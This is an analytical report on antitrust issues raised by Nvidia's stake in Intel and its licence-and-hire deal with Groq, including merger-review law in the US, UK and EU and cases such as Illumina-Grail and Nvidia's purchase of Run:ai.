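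Nvidia's shares don't give it access to Intel's secrets, but the joint engineering may. To fit a GPU chiplet into an Intel processor, Nvidia's engineers need to know the processor's size, power limits and launch date, probably years in advance. They might use these details to work out when Intel plans to offer faster graphics of its own, and for which laptops. Intel will also learn about Nvidia's future GPUs. Companies usually protect such information with a firewall, a set of rules limiting who can see it. Intel's notices to investors don't mention one, though private contracts often include them.

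The partners also have to agree on a price for the GPU part that Nvidia will supply for Intel's joint laptop chip. Intel sells other laptop chips with its own graphics, and a high price for Nvidia's part would make the joint chip expensive and leave Intel's graphics with less competition. These negotiations are legitimate, but they give two competitors regular reasons to talk about costs and customers.

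### Would Intel still want its own GPUs?

Intel doesn't own any Nvidia shares, so the investment gives it no direct reason to protect Nvidia's profits. The joint products might.

Suppose Intel could finish a new GPU for $2 billion, with a 30% chance that the chip would earn $8 billion. The project is worth 0.3 × 8 − 2 = $0.4 billion, so Intel goes ahead. Now suppose that a successful GPU would also cost Intel $1.5 billion in profit from its joint products with Nvidia, because some customers would buy it instead of a joint chip or because Nvidia would order fewer CPUs. The project is then worth 0.3 × (8 − 1.5) − 2 = −$0.05 billion, and Intel drops it.

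This is the replacement effect that Arrow described, except that here it discourages the entrant rather than the incumbent. It can happen without Nvidia asking Intel for anything. The figures are invented, and a stronger project would survive, since one with a 50% chance of success would still be worth $1.25 billion. The danger is to projects that Intel can barely justify, and its GPU plans may well include some, given how many of its AI chips have failed to find customers.

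The overlap is clearest in laptops with powerful built-in graphics. TechSpot expects Serpent Lake to compete with Strix Halo, AMD's processor for expensive laptops. Without Nvidia's chiplet, Intel would have had to build a larger GPU of its own to compete there. Now it could build only smaller ones, for its cheaper processors. That could eventually affect AI chips too, since laptop sales help fund Intel's data-centre GPUs.

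The overlap is smaller in data centres. Intel's custom CPUs will go into Nvidia's AI systems, while its own inference card, Crescent Island, is for ordinary air-cooled servers. Still, a large order from Nvidia could make Intel's managers nervous about bidding against Nvidia for an important customer.

Intel has sold a competitor's graphics before. In 2018 it released Kaby Lake-G, a laptop processor that combined its CPU with an AMD Radeon GPU. In November 2017, the same week it announced the chip, Intel hired AMD's head of graphics, Raja Koduri, to build up its own GPU business. So working with AMD didn't stop Intel from investing in GPUs, and may have been a temporary measure until its own were ready. But the partnership lasted only one generation, and AMD couldn't place huge orders for Intel's CPUs.

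Intel's behaviour since the deal is mildly encouraging. It announced Crescent Island a month after the deal with Nvidia and was still hiring senior GPU designers in June 2026. TechSpot notes that Intel's Arc G3 Extreme processor first appeared in MSI's Claw 8 EX AI+, a handheld gaming device, and that AMD had supplied most of the chips for such devices. But a new chip takes years to develop, so Intel decided to make most of these products before September 2025.

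The theory of actual potential competition is poorly suited to this concern because Intel remains independent and may enter anyway. Suppose the partnership lowers Intel's chance of becoming a serious competitor from 60% to 45%. Customers would lose something valuable, but a judge who asks whether Intel will "probably" enter might see only a difference between two uncertain forecasts.

The partnership itself also falls under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. A promise by Intel to Nvidia not to sell certain GPUs could be unlawful even if Nvidia sold all its shares. Courts would allow some narrower limits if the joint product needed them, such as a rule that Intel may not use Nvidia's confidential designs in its own chips. Nothing public suggests that Intel made a broader promise, but the companies have not published the terms of their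 collaboration.

### Money for Intel and new chips for customers

The clearest benefit of the deal was that it gave Intel money. In the summer of 2025 Intel was shrinking and making large losses, and it had very expensive factories to build. Between August and December it raised about $16 billion from the US government, SoftBank and Nvidia, with Nvidia providing nearly a third. If that money helped Intel keep its GPU engineers, the deal may have strengthened a future competitor to Nvidia.

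However, Intel might have found the money elsewhere. SoftBank, which doesn't sell GPUs, had just paid almost the same price per share. Nvidia's support may have helped Intel more than its cash did, because other investors could infer that the leading AI chip company expected to need Intel's CPUs. Intel's share price rose about sixfold between the announcement and the end of June 2026, which helped it sell $23 billion of new shares. Growing demand for server CPUs also contributed to that rise, probably more than Nvidia's investment did.

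Intel's need for money is now a weaker argument for Nvidia's stake. Intel has since raised far more on its own, and Nvidia later sold Intel stock to other investors, which took no cash from Intel.

The other benefit is better products. Many AI customers have years of software written for x86 processors, while Nvidia's own CPUs use Arm's instruction set. A fast connection between an x86 CPU and Nvidia's GPUs would save those customers from switching to Arm. Maruccia, in *Intel and Nvidia's superchip plans blend CPUs, GPUs, and big money*, expects the link to move data faster than PCI Express. The joint chip could also bring the speed of a separate graphics card to thinner and cheaper laptops, where AMD currently has the strongest chips that combine a CPU and GPU.

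A court would consider these benefits, but it would ask whether they depended on the investment. Nvidia could have ordered custom CPUs and sold chiplets to Intel without buying any stock. A shareholding can make a long project safer, because each partner has some reason to want the other to succeed. But Nvidia sold a quarter of its Intel shares before either joint product reached customers, so it doesn't seem to consider the full stake necessary.

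### AMD and other chipmakers

AMD makes both CPUs and GPUs, so it competes with both Intel and Nvidia. Besides Nvidia, it is the only large seller of separate graphics cards. If the joint laptop chip takes sales from AMD because it is better, customers gain and antitrust law does not prohibit that. Reuters reported that the deal could pose risks for AMD and TSMC, but harm to those companies would not necessarily weaken competition.

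It would be a more serious problem if Nvidia let Intel's x86 CPUs use NVLink but refused AMD's. In 2020 Nvidia used AMD's CPUs in its own AI servers because they had a faster version of PCI Express than Intel's. Without access to NVLink, AMD couldn't win that business back simply by making a better CPU. AMD would also have less money to spend on GPUs, where it is one of Nvidia's few established competitors.

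Nvidia has reasons not to reserve its NVLink connection for Intel, and it has offered the connection to other CPU designers, including Qualcomm and Fujitsu, under a programme called NVLink Fusion. A monopolist has no general duty to help a competitor, so AMD would need evidence of something worse than a refusal, such as a payment to Intel for excluding AMD. So far AMD shows no sign of serious damage. Its data-centre revenue grew by 97% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes, although the joint Nvidia-Intel products that might hurt it are not yet on sale.

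Intel could also treat other companies' GPUs worse than Nvidia's. Its CPUs run a large share of the world's servers, and a start-up's AI card usually has to work with them. Intel's duty under the FTC's 2010 order to keep PCI Express open has ended, and it now has a reason to favour Nvidia's GPUs over AMD's or a start-up's. But it also has a good reason to keep PCI Express working well, since its own graphics cards and Crescent Island depend on it.

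The partnership may also have a less visible effect on technical standards. In 2024 Intel, AMD, Google, Microsoft and others founded UALink, a group developing an open alternative to NVLink. A good open standard would let customers combine many chips from different companies, which would weaken one of the main reasons they stay with Nvidia. If Intel lost interest in UALink because it could already use NVLink, every other maker of AI chips would find it harder to compete. This harm could fit the guideline on entrenching a dominant position better than the theories about Intel's own entry, since UALink helps Nvidia's competitors whether or not Intel ever sells a good GPU.

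The deal could also have reduced competition in CPUs, because Nvidia was a likely entrant. It hasn't so far, since Nvidia still sells its own CPUs for PCs and data centres. The announcement did not commit Nvidia to making its GPUs in Intel's factories instead of TSMC's, and TechSpot cites a rumour that TSMC will make the joint laptop chip.

### The government as regulator and shareholder

The US government holds 433.3 million Intel shares, or 9.9% of the company, according to 권 (2026), in *엔비디아, 경쟁사 인텔 주식 42조원어치 보유*. It also has a warrant to buy a further 4.9% at a set price. It acquired the stake in August 2025, less than a month before Intel signed its agreement with Nvidia. In return, it released $8.9 billion in grants that Intel had already won, mostly under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories. The government took no board seat or role in running the company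 (Fortune, 2025).

Intel's shares rose by about 30% before trading opened on the day the companies announced Nvidia's investment. A rise of that size would add roughly $3 billion to the value of the government's 433.3 million shares. The government was therefore reviewing a deal that had raised the value of its own stake, and it would probably have lost money by blocking the deal.

The Commerce Department holds the government's stake in Intel, and staff at the FTC, which reviews mergers, gain nothing if Intel's price goes up. But the president appoints both the FTC's commissioners and the commerce secretary, and he had publicly celebrated the government's stake as a good deal. Lichtenberg quotes the same analyst wondering whether the government "had any hand" in Nvidia's investment. Huang told reporters at the announcement that the Trump administration had not been involved.

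Documents from the shareholder lawsuit add to the doubts. *'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026) relays WIRED's account of the administration's talks with Intel. A Commerce Department lawyer told Intel's chief financial officer not to mistake the talks for a negotiation, and advised the company to consider how useful it would be to have the administration on its side, including with customers. Nvidia, a major potential customer, agreed to invest about three weeks after Intel's board accepted the government's terms. The documents don't show that anyone in the administration arranged this investment, but they make it reasonable to ask whether someone did.

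President Trump has also involved himself in Nvidia's affairs. Huamani and Madhani (2026) reported in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* that Trump took credit when the board decided in November 2026 to reinstate Huang after a scandal. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," he said. His remark suggests that officials reviewing any later case against Nvidia might know what the president wanted, but it is not evidence about the FTC's decision to clear the Intel deal, which came almost a year earlier.

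Politics did not necessarily decide the review. An impartial agency could easily have cleared a 4.4% stake that came with no special rights. Maruccia contrasts the clearance with the FTC's opposition to Nvidia's purchase of Arm, and links the change to the influence of the agency's Trump-era leadership. But the Arm deal would have given Nvidia complete control of a supplier to many of its competitors, so the contrast is weaker evidence of political influence than it seems. The Justice Department is also investigating several of Nvidia's other deals, which it would be unlikely to do if the company had full political protection.

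The government's interests don't all favour Nvidia, because as a shareholder in Intel it would profit if Intel took a large part of the GPU market. But shareholders want high profits even when customers would be better off with lower prices, so the government's investment might also do very well if Intel settled into a comfortable partnership and earned a steady income from Nvidia's success.

A published explanation from the FTC could have shown whether anyone had examined the joint engineering agreement or only the shares. Clearance doesn't protect a deal from a later challenge, so the same conflict would come up again if the evidence changed. States and private companies can also sue under Section 7, which provides some check. AMD could sue if reduced competition harmed it, but not merely because the joint chips were better.

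The shareholder lawsuit over the government's Intel stake won't decide any of these antitrust questions. Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, sued in a Delaware state court in March 2026, alleging that the board gave in to "extortion" and that no law allowed the government to take the shares. He wants the court to cancel them. Intel's lawyers reply that the board negotiated and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants. The case moved to federal court in April. On 21 May Intel, its directors and the Commerce Department asked Judge Richard Andrews to dismiss it, according to Justia's *Paisner v. Tan et al* (2026). Stan reports that Andrews will hold a hearing on 10 December. If Paisner won, the government would lose its financial interest in Intel, but Nvidia would keep its shares.

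### Evidence that would show harm

A cancelled Intel GPU would prove little, because Intel cancelled several before Nvidia became a shareholder. It also has an innocent reason to spend less on GPUs now, since it can't make enough CPUs to meet demand. An investigator would need more specific evidence, such as:

- an Intel budget document that gives the joint chips, or Nvidia's likely reaction, as a reason to cancel or shrink a GPU
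- a contract that limits the speed of Intel's own graphics, or that ties Nvidia's CPU orders to Intel's GPU plans
- a change in Nvidia's prices or launch dates soon after its engineers learned about an unannounced Intel product
- worse support for AMD's or a start-up's GPUs on Intel's CPUs, without a technical reason

An investigator could also use the method of the drug study by Cunningham and colleagues and compare Intel projects that overlap with Nvidia's products with those that don't. If Intel cut its high-end laptop graphics after September 2025 but kept funding equally risky projects that don't overlap, the partnership would be a more likely cause than a general shortage of money or factory space. There would be only a handful of projects to compare, so the results could support other evidence but not replace it.

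The best evidence that the stake had not harmed competition would be Intel winning a large GPU order because its chip was cheaper than Nvidia's. A win in 2027 would still mostly reflect decisions made before the deal. Chips that Intel began to plan after the deal may not reach customers until about 2029, so to judge its effect sooner, one would have to look at Intel's budgets and contracts.

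## Can licensing a rival's technology and hiring its staff count as a merger?

Nvidia's purchase of Intel shares went through the usual merger review. Two days before that purchase closed, Nvidia announced a deal with Groq that was more than three times as large but did not go through the same review. Nvidia licensed the start-up's technology and hired many of the people who had developed it, but did not buy the company. If the law doesn't treat this as a merger, a dominant firm can take most of what makes a young rival a threat without notifying the agencies.

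### What Nvidia got for its money

Groq was almost ten years old and designed a chip it calls a language processing unit (LPU), which only does inference. An LPU keeps the AI model in memory on the chip. It can read this memory much faster than a GPU can read the separate memory beside it, but each LPU has very little. Groq's first LPU held about 230 megabytes, so a 70-gigabyte model needed more than 300 of them. The design suits customers who will pay for very quick answers. Groq also avoided two shortages that hold back other start-ups, because its chip used no high-bandwidth memory and was made by GlobalFoundries instead of TSMC.

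On 24 December 2025, Groq announced that Nvidia would take a non-exclusive licence to its inference technology, and that founder Jonathan Ross, president Sunny Madra and other employees would join Nvidia to work on the licensed technology. Simon Edwards became Groq's chief executive, and the company kept GroqCloud, which rents out computing on its chips. The Korean news site iNews24 reported that about 150 to 200 engineers moved to Nvidia.

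Some reports put the price of Nvidia's deal with Groq at $17 billion and others at $20 billion. Nvidia agreed to pay Groq the lower amount, and the higher one probably includes stock given to the employees who moved to Nvidia. Nvidia's annual filing lists $13.0 billion paid at closing and $4.0 billion payable within a year, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). In its next quarterly filing, Nvidia (2026) listed $3.96 billion as still owed for the Groq licence. Nvidia also gave the employees roughly $3 billion in restricted stock, which employees usually receive in stages if they stay, according to court papers from a shareholder lawsuit described in 金融界's *Groq遭起诉* (2026).

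Nvidia recorded $2.5 billion of the price as technology and $14.4 billion, about 85%, as goodwill. Goodwill is what remains of a purchase price after the buyer has valued every asset it can identify separately. Under US accounting rules, it arises only when a company buys a business, and it includes the value of a trained workforce. Antitrust law has its own definitions, so this accounting doesn't make the deal a merger. But Nvidia would have some trouble convincing a judge that it had bought only a licence.

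A few months before the deal, Groq had raised $750 million at a valuation of about $7 billion, according to Kazimirov's analysis in the antitrust publication ProMarket. Stanciuc puts the valuation at $3.5 billion. Nvidia paid more than twice the higher figure. An incumbent protecting a monopoly would pay such a premium, but so might any company that could sell the technology to far more customers than Groq could.

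Groq has since been raising $650 million to rebuild, Stanciuc reports. Techzine's *Nvidia pays Groq $20B without technically acquiring it* predicted that Groq would effectively disappear from the AI chip market, and later events fit that prediction. *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal* (Downing, 2026) reports that by October 2026, Groq was planning to install Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX racks, which use Groq's own technology. GroqCloud can still compete with other cloud services, but those racks don't give customers an alternative to Nvidia's chips.

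### Why the deal may have needed no filing

The HSR Act requires advance notice of large purchases of shares or assets. Employees don't count as assets under the Act, so a company can hire any number of them without filing.

Whether a licence counts as an asset depends on what the owner gives up. Under a fully exclusive licence, nobody but the licensee may use the technology, not even the owner. The FTC has long treated such a licence as the purchase of an asset, much like the sale of a patent. Under a non-exclusive licence, the owner can still use the technology and license it to others, so companies normally don't file for merger review. Nvidia's deal with Groq combined a non-exclusive licence with hiring, neither of which usually requires notice. According to Techzine's *U.S. investigates Nvidia’s acqui-hire of Groq*, which relays a Bloomberg report, nobody filed the deal for review.

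A federal rule, 16 CFR 801.90, limits this freedom. If companies structure a deal to avoid notification, the agencies disregard the structure and apply the HSR Act to "the substance of the transaction". Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal quoted the rule in a March 2026 letter to Nvidia, but replaced its references to the HSR Act with "[antitrust law]", which makes it look broader than it is (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). The rule only determines whether the companies should have filed. To use it, the Justice Department would have to prove that Nvidia and Groq meant to avoid filing and that the deal was in substance a purchase large enough to report.

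Intent to avoid a merger review is hard to prove when a deal's structure has other advantages. An obvious one here was speed. Nvidia announced a processor based on Groq's technology on 16 March 2026, less than twelve weeks after the deal, whereas the review of a complex merger often takes nine to twelve months. But speed isn't a very safe defence, since much of the time Nvidia saved was the time a review would have taken. In 2019 Canon and Toshiba paid $2.5 million each after the Justice Department alleged that they had used a shell company to avoid filing before Canon bought Toshiba's medical-equipment business. Speed mattered in that deal too, because Toshiba wanted the money before its financial year ended.

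The structure may also have been expensive. The plaintiffs say that because Nvidia did not buy Groq, the $17 billion fee counted as taxable income for the start-up. At the federal rate of 21%, the tax could reach about $3.6 billion before deductions such as past losses. Companies rarely accept a cost like that without a good reason. Nvidia may have wanted the engineers at once, had no use for Groq's cloud business, or wanted to avoid a regulatory review like the one its attempted purchase of Arm faced.

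The penalty for failing to file would hardly matter to Nvidia. The maximum was $53,088 a day in 2025. At that rate, the penalty from the day of the announcement to 5 December 2026 would be about $18 million, or roughly 0.1% of what Nvidia agreed to pay Groq.

### The investigations and the shareholder lawsuit

On 16 January 2026, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, announced that the agency would look into "acquihires", deals in which a company buys a start-up mainly for its staff. On 4 February, Warren, Blumenthal and Senator Ron Wyden wrote to both antitrust agencies (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). They called the Groq deal and two others "de facto mergers" and asked the agencies to block or reverse any that broke the law. In the March letter to Nvidia, Warren and Blumenthal asked why it had not bought Groq outright, what percentage of Groq's staff it had hired, and whether other companies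 could still license the LPU.

By then the Justice Department was investigating the deal. It opened the inquiry soon after the companies announced the deal and has sent Nvidia a formal request for information, according to a New York Times story reported in Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026). Bloomberg's sources said the questions about Groq had become part of a wider antitrust investigation of Nvidia that began in 2024. By early December 2026, the department had not announced a lawsuit over the deal or an end to the inquiry.

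In October 2026, two former Groq engineers, Joshua Rubin and Benjamin Serebrin, also challenged the deal in a Delaware lawsuit against Groq's directors and a former officer. They left Groq before the deal but still own shares. According to Law360's *Groq Investors Sue Over Nvidia's $20B 'Reverse Acqui-Hire'*, they allege that the defendants handed over Groq's technology and engineers without a shareholder vote or a serious attempt to get the best price. Groq calls the suit baseless and says the deal gave its investors and employees substantial value.

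The plaintiffs mainly complain that Nvidia paid shareholders too little, and they bring no antitrust claim. But Delaware law requires a shareholder vote before a company sells substantially all its assets, so the judge may have to consider how much of Groq was left after the deal. A finding that little remained would help the Justice Department argue that the licence was really a sale, though it would not bind an antitrust court.

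### Could the government still challenge it under Section 7?

In the United States, Section 7 of the Clayton Act covers the purchase of "any part of the assets" of another company, whether or not the buyer gains control or the deal required a filing. Stanciuc writes that antitrust law generally focuses on whether control of a company has changed hands, and that a non-exclusive licence doesn't transfer control, but that focus is too narrow for US law.

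Courts have read "assets" broadly. In 1960 a federal judge in New York held that an exclusive licence to distribute old films to television was an acquisition under Section 7, although the government lost that case on other grounds. In 1981 an appeals court accepted that patents could be assets too. Nvidia's licence from Groq is a harder case because it is non-exclusive and Groq kept its rights. The government would probably argue that Nvidia had acquired the rights, the know-how and the team as a package, and Nvidia's own accounts would support that argument.

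The government would then have to prove probable harm to competition. Kazimirov sees little doubt that Nvidia and Groq were direct competitors. Groq was already selling inference on its own chips, so the government wouldn't need to predict whether it would enter the market. But Groq expected revenue of only $500 million, while Nvidia's data-centre business took in $193.7 billion in its last financial year. If Nvidia had 90% of the market, Groq had about 0.2%, and a full merger would have raised the HHI by only about 40 points, too little for the agencies to presume harm. A judge might accept a narrower market, such as chips for very fast inference, where Groq's share would be much larger. Otherwise the government would have to show that Groq mattered more to competition than its sales suggest.

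The most specific evidence of this concerns OpenAI. The senators' March letter cites a Reuters report that OpenAI was considering Groq's chips for some inference work, and that Nvidia's deal "shut down" the talks. OpenAI later agreed to buy three gigawatts of dedicated inference capacity from Nvidia. If Nvidia's documents showed that it knew about the talks and wanted to end them, they would be as useful to the government as the emails in the Edwards case. But OpenAI had other options, and in January 2026 it signed a large contract with Cerebras, another maker of fast inference chips.

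If the government proved that Nvidia is a monopolist, it could also sue under Section 2 and rely on the lenient test from the Microsoft case. Hiring people is lawful in itself, so the government would still need to show that the deal was a way to exclude a rival rather than to make a better product.

### Nvidia's defence

Nvidia's spokesperson called the deal "a prime example of the American system working as designed". Stanciuc objects that the spokesperson defended the deal's result without answering the question about its structure, but Nvidia still has a serious case.

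Groq still exists and still owns its technology. Nvidia paid $17 billion for a non-exclusive agreement, which would be a poor way to keep the LPU from competitors because Groq can still license it to others, including AMD.

The engineers were also entitled to leave. California, where Groq is based, doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and the Justice Department has prosecuted companies for agreeing not to hire each other's workers. It would be strange for the department to stop a chip designer from taking a better job because of the new employer's success. Blocking such moves would also make start-ups riskier places to work.

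Nvidia also did not shelve the product. It reported in its second-quarter results that Vera Rubin, the platform that includes the Groq-based racks, was in full production. Groq could hardly have reached so many customers so soon on its own. Kazimirov, who criticizes the deal, accepts that Groq's engineers could speed up inference on Nvidia's systems and ease the memory shortage.

The non-exclusive licence is a weak defence of the deal because, as Warren and Blumenthal point out, the technology is worth less to anyone else now that its designers work for Nvidia. A company that took a licence today would have to improve the designs without most of the people who understand them best, in a field where Nvidia releases a new chip every year. The non-exclusive terms are also poor evidence that Nvidia was happy to share, because an exclusive licence would probably have required a filing. An analyst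 at the investment firm Bernstein, quoted in IEEE ComSoc's *Groq and Nvidia in non-exclusive AI Inference technology licensing agreement* (2025), suggested that the structure might keep the "fiction of competition" alive. Nvidia's most convincing answer would be to point to another chipmaker that had taken a licence and launched a good product.

The engineers are free to leave Nvidia too, but leaving could cost them a lot. If $3 billion in restricted stock went to 150 to 200 people, the average would be $15 million to $20 million each, although executives probably received much more than most engineers. A start-up that wanted to hire the team back could not easily match those grants.

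The new racks benefit customers, but customers could still be worse off overall if Nvidia no longer has to compete with Groq on price.

### Inflection, Poolside and similar deals

Large technology companies had used this kind of deal several times before Nvidia turned to Groq.

| Deal | Reported payment | Who moved | Did the start-up compete with the buyer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, 2024 | About $650 million | Most of the staff | Yes, in chatbots and AI models |
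| Google and Windsurf, 2025 | $2.4 billion | The chief executive, a co-founder and the research team | Yes, in coding assistants |
| Nvidia and Enfabrica, 2025 | Over $900 million | The chief executive and others | Partly, in chips that connect GPUs |
| Nvidia and Groq, 2025 | $17 billion, plus about $3 billion in stock | About 150 to 200 engineers | Yes, in inference chips |
| Nvidia and Poolside | $6 billion | 109 people | Not in chips |

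Amazon made a similar agreement with Adept in 2024, and Google with Character.AI. Kazimirov describes the licence fee in all of these deals as a way to cash out the start-up's investors and buy back employees' shares, while keeping the remaining company alive for a time. Inflection used its fee to repay its investors, according to IEEE ComSoc. Shareholders in an ordinary takeover are paid in much the same way, except that they also give up their shares.

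The FTC opened an investigation into whether Microsoft had structured the Inflection deal to avoid review. In September 2024, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team, together with the related agreements, could count as a merger. The test in UK law is whether two "enterprises" have ceased to be distinct, and the authority accepted that a team and its know-how could be part of an enterprise. It cleared the deal because Inflection was not a strong competitor.

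The British reasoning fits Groq well, although a US court would have to apply a differently worded law. The ground for clearance fits less well, because Groq did not look like a company about to fail. Kazimirov notes that Groq's valuation was higher than those of Inflection, Adept and Character.AI combined, and that it reportedly had no plans to sell.

Poolside develops AI models that write software. According to Stanciuc, Nvidia paid $6 billion to license Poolside's "model factory", the system it uses to produce models. Poolside didn't make chips, so the deal is little evidence of whether Nvidia removes competitors. It is more relevant to whether Nvidia chose the structure on purpose. Nvidia is also in talks with the Korean chip designer Rebellions, and Stanciuc argues that a pattern makes it harder to treat each deal as an isolated business decision. But a company might use a structure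 repeatedly because it is quick and its lawyers already have the documents. The Justice Department would need to know what alternatives Nvidia considered and why it rejected them.

### Can a court put Groq back together?

When du Pont had to give up its stake in General Motors, it could distribute or sell the shares. But a court can't order engineers to work for Groq, and Kazimirov notes that enforcers can't use an injunction to stop people changing jobs. Nvidia's engineers have also learned how the LPU works, and Nvidia's customers are buying systems that depend on it. Stanciuc thinks the Justice Department probably couldn't force Nvidia to unwind the deal.

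A judge could try a more limited remedy, such as requiring Nvidia to license its improvements to Groq and other chipmakers on fair terms. That would help a competitor that already had good engineers. The judge could also require Nvidia to let the former Groq employees keep their stock if they leave. This might lead to a new start-up, though nobody could make the engineers found one.

Kazimirov had earlier proposed a different remedy for AI developers. If Google or Microsoft absorbed a small developer's team, it would have to give up some of its influence over a larger developer, such as Anthropic or OpenAI. He doubts this would work for Nvidia, which has no comparable ties to its direct competitors. Its stake in Intel is perhaps the closest equivalent, but making Nvidia sell its remaining Intel shares would do almost nothing to replace Groq.

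Advance notice therefore matters more for a licence-and-hire deal than for an ordinary takeover, because the best time to act is before the engineers change employers. If Nvidia had bought all of Groq, a court could have ordered it to run Groq separately while the case continued, and another buyer might later have taken over a working business.

### When does hiring remove a competitor?

Suppose again that a start-up has a 20% chance of entering a market and saving customers 30, an expected saving of 6. If it loses its team and its chance of entry falls to 2%, customers lose 5.4 of that expected saving, almost as much as if the incumbent had bought the company and closed it. If another firm takes a licence and raises the chance of entry back to 12%, customers lose only 2.4, although the start-up's ownership is the same in both cases.

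Most hiring does nothing like this, even when a very large company hires from a very small one. Several facts would help an investigator to tell the difference:

- *Who gets paid.* In ordinary recruitment, the old employer gets nothing and usually tries to keep its staff. Groq received billions of dollars and announced the departures itself.
- *Whether the licence and the job offers depended on each other.* If the fee would have fallen when too few engineers accepted, a court would have good reason to judge the two together. The companies have not published the contract.
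- *How many of the essential people left.* The total number matters less than whether those who stayed could design another chip.
- *What happened to the next product.* Groq would look much more like a surviving competitor if it had a budget, a design team and a launch date for a new LPU of its own. Its plan to install Nvidia's racks points the other way, although some of the $650 million could pay for a new design.
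- *What the buyer expected.* A forecast of sales from Groq's technology would support Nvidia's account. A forecast of sales it would lose if Groq stayed independent would support the government's.

The Justice Department can demand most of this evidence from Nvidia, but some of it may become public first through the Delaware lawsuit. If the judge lets that case proceed, the plaintiffs will probably ask for the contract and Groq's board records.

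## How do other countries review purchases of young chip firms?

Nvidia and Groq may have avoided a filing by how they structured their deal. In much of the world, a dominant firm could buy a chip start-up outright without filing, because the duty to notify depends on the companies' sales. The main US threshold depends on the deal's value, so it can cover an expensive start-up with no sales, although purchases of foreign companies with few US sales or assets are exempt.

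The European Commission's main test for reviewing a merger requires combined worldwide sales above €5 billion and EU sales above €250 million for each of at least two of the companies. A second test sets lower thresholds for sales spread over several member states, but at least two companies must still have EU sales above €100 million each. A chip start-up spends years on its design before it sells much, so its EU sales would usually fall below both minimums.

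WhatsApp had so little revenue that even Facebook's $19 billion purchase of it fell below the EU thresholds for merger review. The European Commission could review the deal only because three member states had jurisdiction under their own laws and Facebook asked for a single EU review instead.

### Deal values, call-in powers and shares of supply

Governments have since tried several ways to reach such deals.

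| Authority | When it can review the purchase of a small company |
|---|---|
| Germany | The price is above €400 million and the target has substantial operations in Germany |
| Austria | The price is above €200 million and the target is active in Austria to a significant extent |
| Italy | The authority sees a concrete risk to competition and calls the deal in, up to six months after closing |
| United Kingdom | Together the companies supply at least 25% of some product in the UK, and the deal increases that share |
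| United Kingdom, since January 2025 | One company has a 33% share and UK sales above £350 million, and the other has some link to the UK |
| South Korea | The price is at least 600 billion won and the target has substantial activities in Korea, which can include research |

The German, Austrian and Italian rules also set conditions on the companies' sales, but a buyer as large as Nvidia would easily meet most of them.

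Companies can usually predict whether a deal-value threshold applies, since they know the price. They can also adjust the price to stay below the threshold, as Edwards may have done when it bought JC Medical for just under the US threshold. The requirement for local operations is harder to apply. A start-up with twenty engineers in Munich has a clear link to Germany, but a start-up may not if it only has a few German customers testing its software.

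Call-in powers are harder to avoid, because an authority can review any deal that concerns it. But the buyer may not know for months whether the authority will review the purchase, and founders may get a lower price as a result. Most start-up purchases do no harm, so an authority that used this power often would make many harmless deals riskier to catch a few bad ones.

Britain's share-of-supply test is unusually flexible because the regulator can choose how to measure the share. In 2019 it justified reviewing the drug company Roche's purchase of Spark, which had no UK sales of the relevant treatment, by counting the UK employees and patents involved in developing such treatments, and then cleared the deal. By the same reasoning it could review the purchase of a chip designer that has engineers in Bristol but no British customers. The newer British test doesn't require the two companies to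 overlap, so it suits reviews of a dominant firm's purchase of a start-up in a neighbouring market.

### What the Illumina judgment changed

In 2021 the Commission tried to close the gap without new legislation. Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation lets member states refer a deal to the Commission even if it falls below the EU thresholds. It was originally meant to help countries that had no merger law of their own. The Commission began inviting countries to also refer deals that fell below their national thresholds.

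The first major case was Illumina's purchase of Grail, a developer of cancer tests. The FTC was also fighting the deal. Grail had no sales in Europe, but France referred the purchase to the European Commission, and several other countries joined the referral. The Commission prohibited the deal in 2022, and in 2023 fined Illumina €432 million for closing it during the review.

On 3 September 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission should not have taken the case. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright explains that a member state can't refer a deal unless its own authority has jurisdiction under national law. Companies rely on thresholds to know in advance who will review their merger, and the Commission's approach had removed that certainty. The Commission withdrew its decisions and the fine, but Illumina had already spun off Grail in June.

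The judgment immediately affected licence-and-hire deals. Seven countries had asked the Commission to examine Microsoft's agreement with Inflection, but they withdrew their requests that month and the Commission dropped the matter.

Two other routes remained. A country with a call-in power has jurisdiction under its own law, so it can apparently still refer a deal it has called in. And in Towercast, a 2023 case about French television transmission, the Court of Justice had held that an authority can examine a purchase after it closes as an abuse of a dominant position, even if no merger rule required a filing. The authority has to prove dominance, as in a Section 2 case in the United States.

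### Nvidia and Run:ai

Italy tested the first of these routes less than two months after the Illumina judgment, when it referred Nvidia's $700 million purchase of Run:ai to the Commission. Run:ai, an Israeli start-up, makes orchestration software, which divides a cluster of GPUs among many users' jobs so that fewer chips sit idle. According to IEU Monitoring (2024), which republished the Commission's announcement, Run:ai's revenues were negligible, so the deal fell below the EU thresholds. The price was well above the German and Austrian thresholds, but the referral came from Italy, whose authority had first called the deal in.

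The Commission accepted the referral on 31 October 2024. It said the deal threatened to significantly affect competition in the markets where the two companies were active, as ANSA's *EU to assess Nvidia's acquisition of Run:ai* (2024) reports.

Nvidia could have used Run:ai against competitors in two ways. It could have made its GPUs work badly with other companies' orchestration software, so that customers had to use Run:ai. Or it could have kept Run:ai's software from working well with other companies' GPUs, so that a customer who relied on the software would have had trouble moving to AMD. Article 19 (2024), a group that campaigns for free expression, argued against clearing the deal in a submission to the Commission. It feared Nvidia would shut out other chip suppliers and bundle the software with its GPUs.

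The Commission cleared the deal without conditions on 20 December. It accepted that Nvidia was dominant in data-centre GPUs but found, according to Data Center Dynamics, that Nvidia had neither the technical ability nor the incentive to make its GPUs less compatible with competing software. On the risk to other GPU makers, it found that Run:ai did not have a significant position and that customers had enough alternatives.

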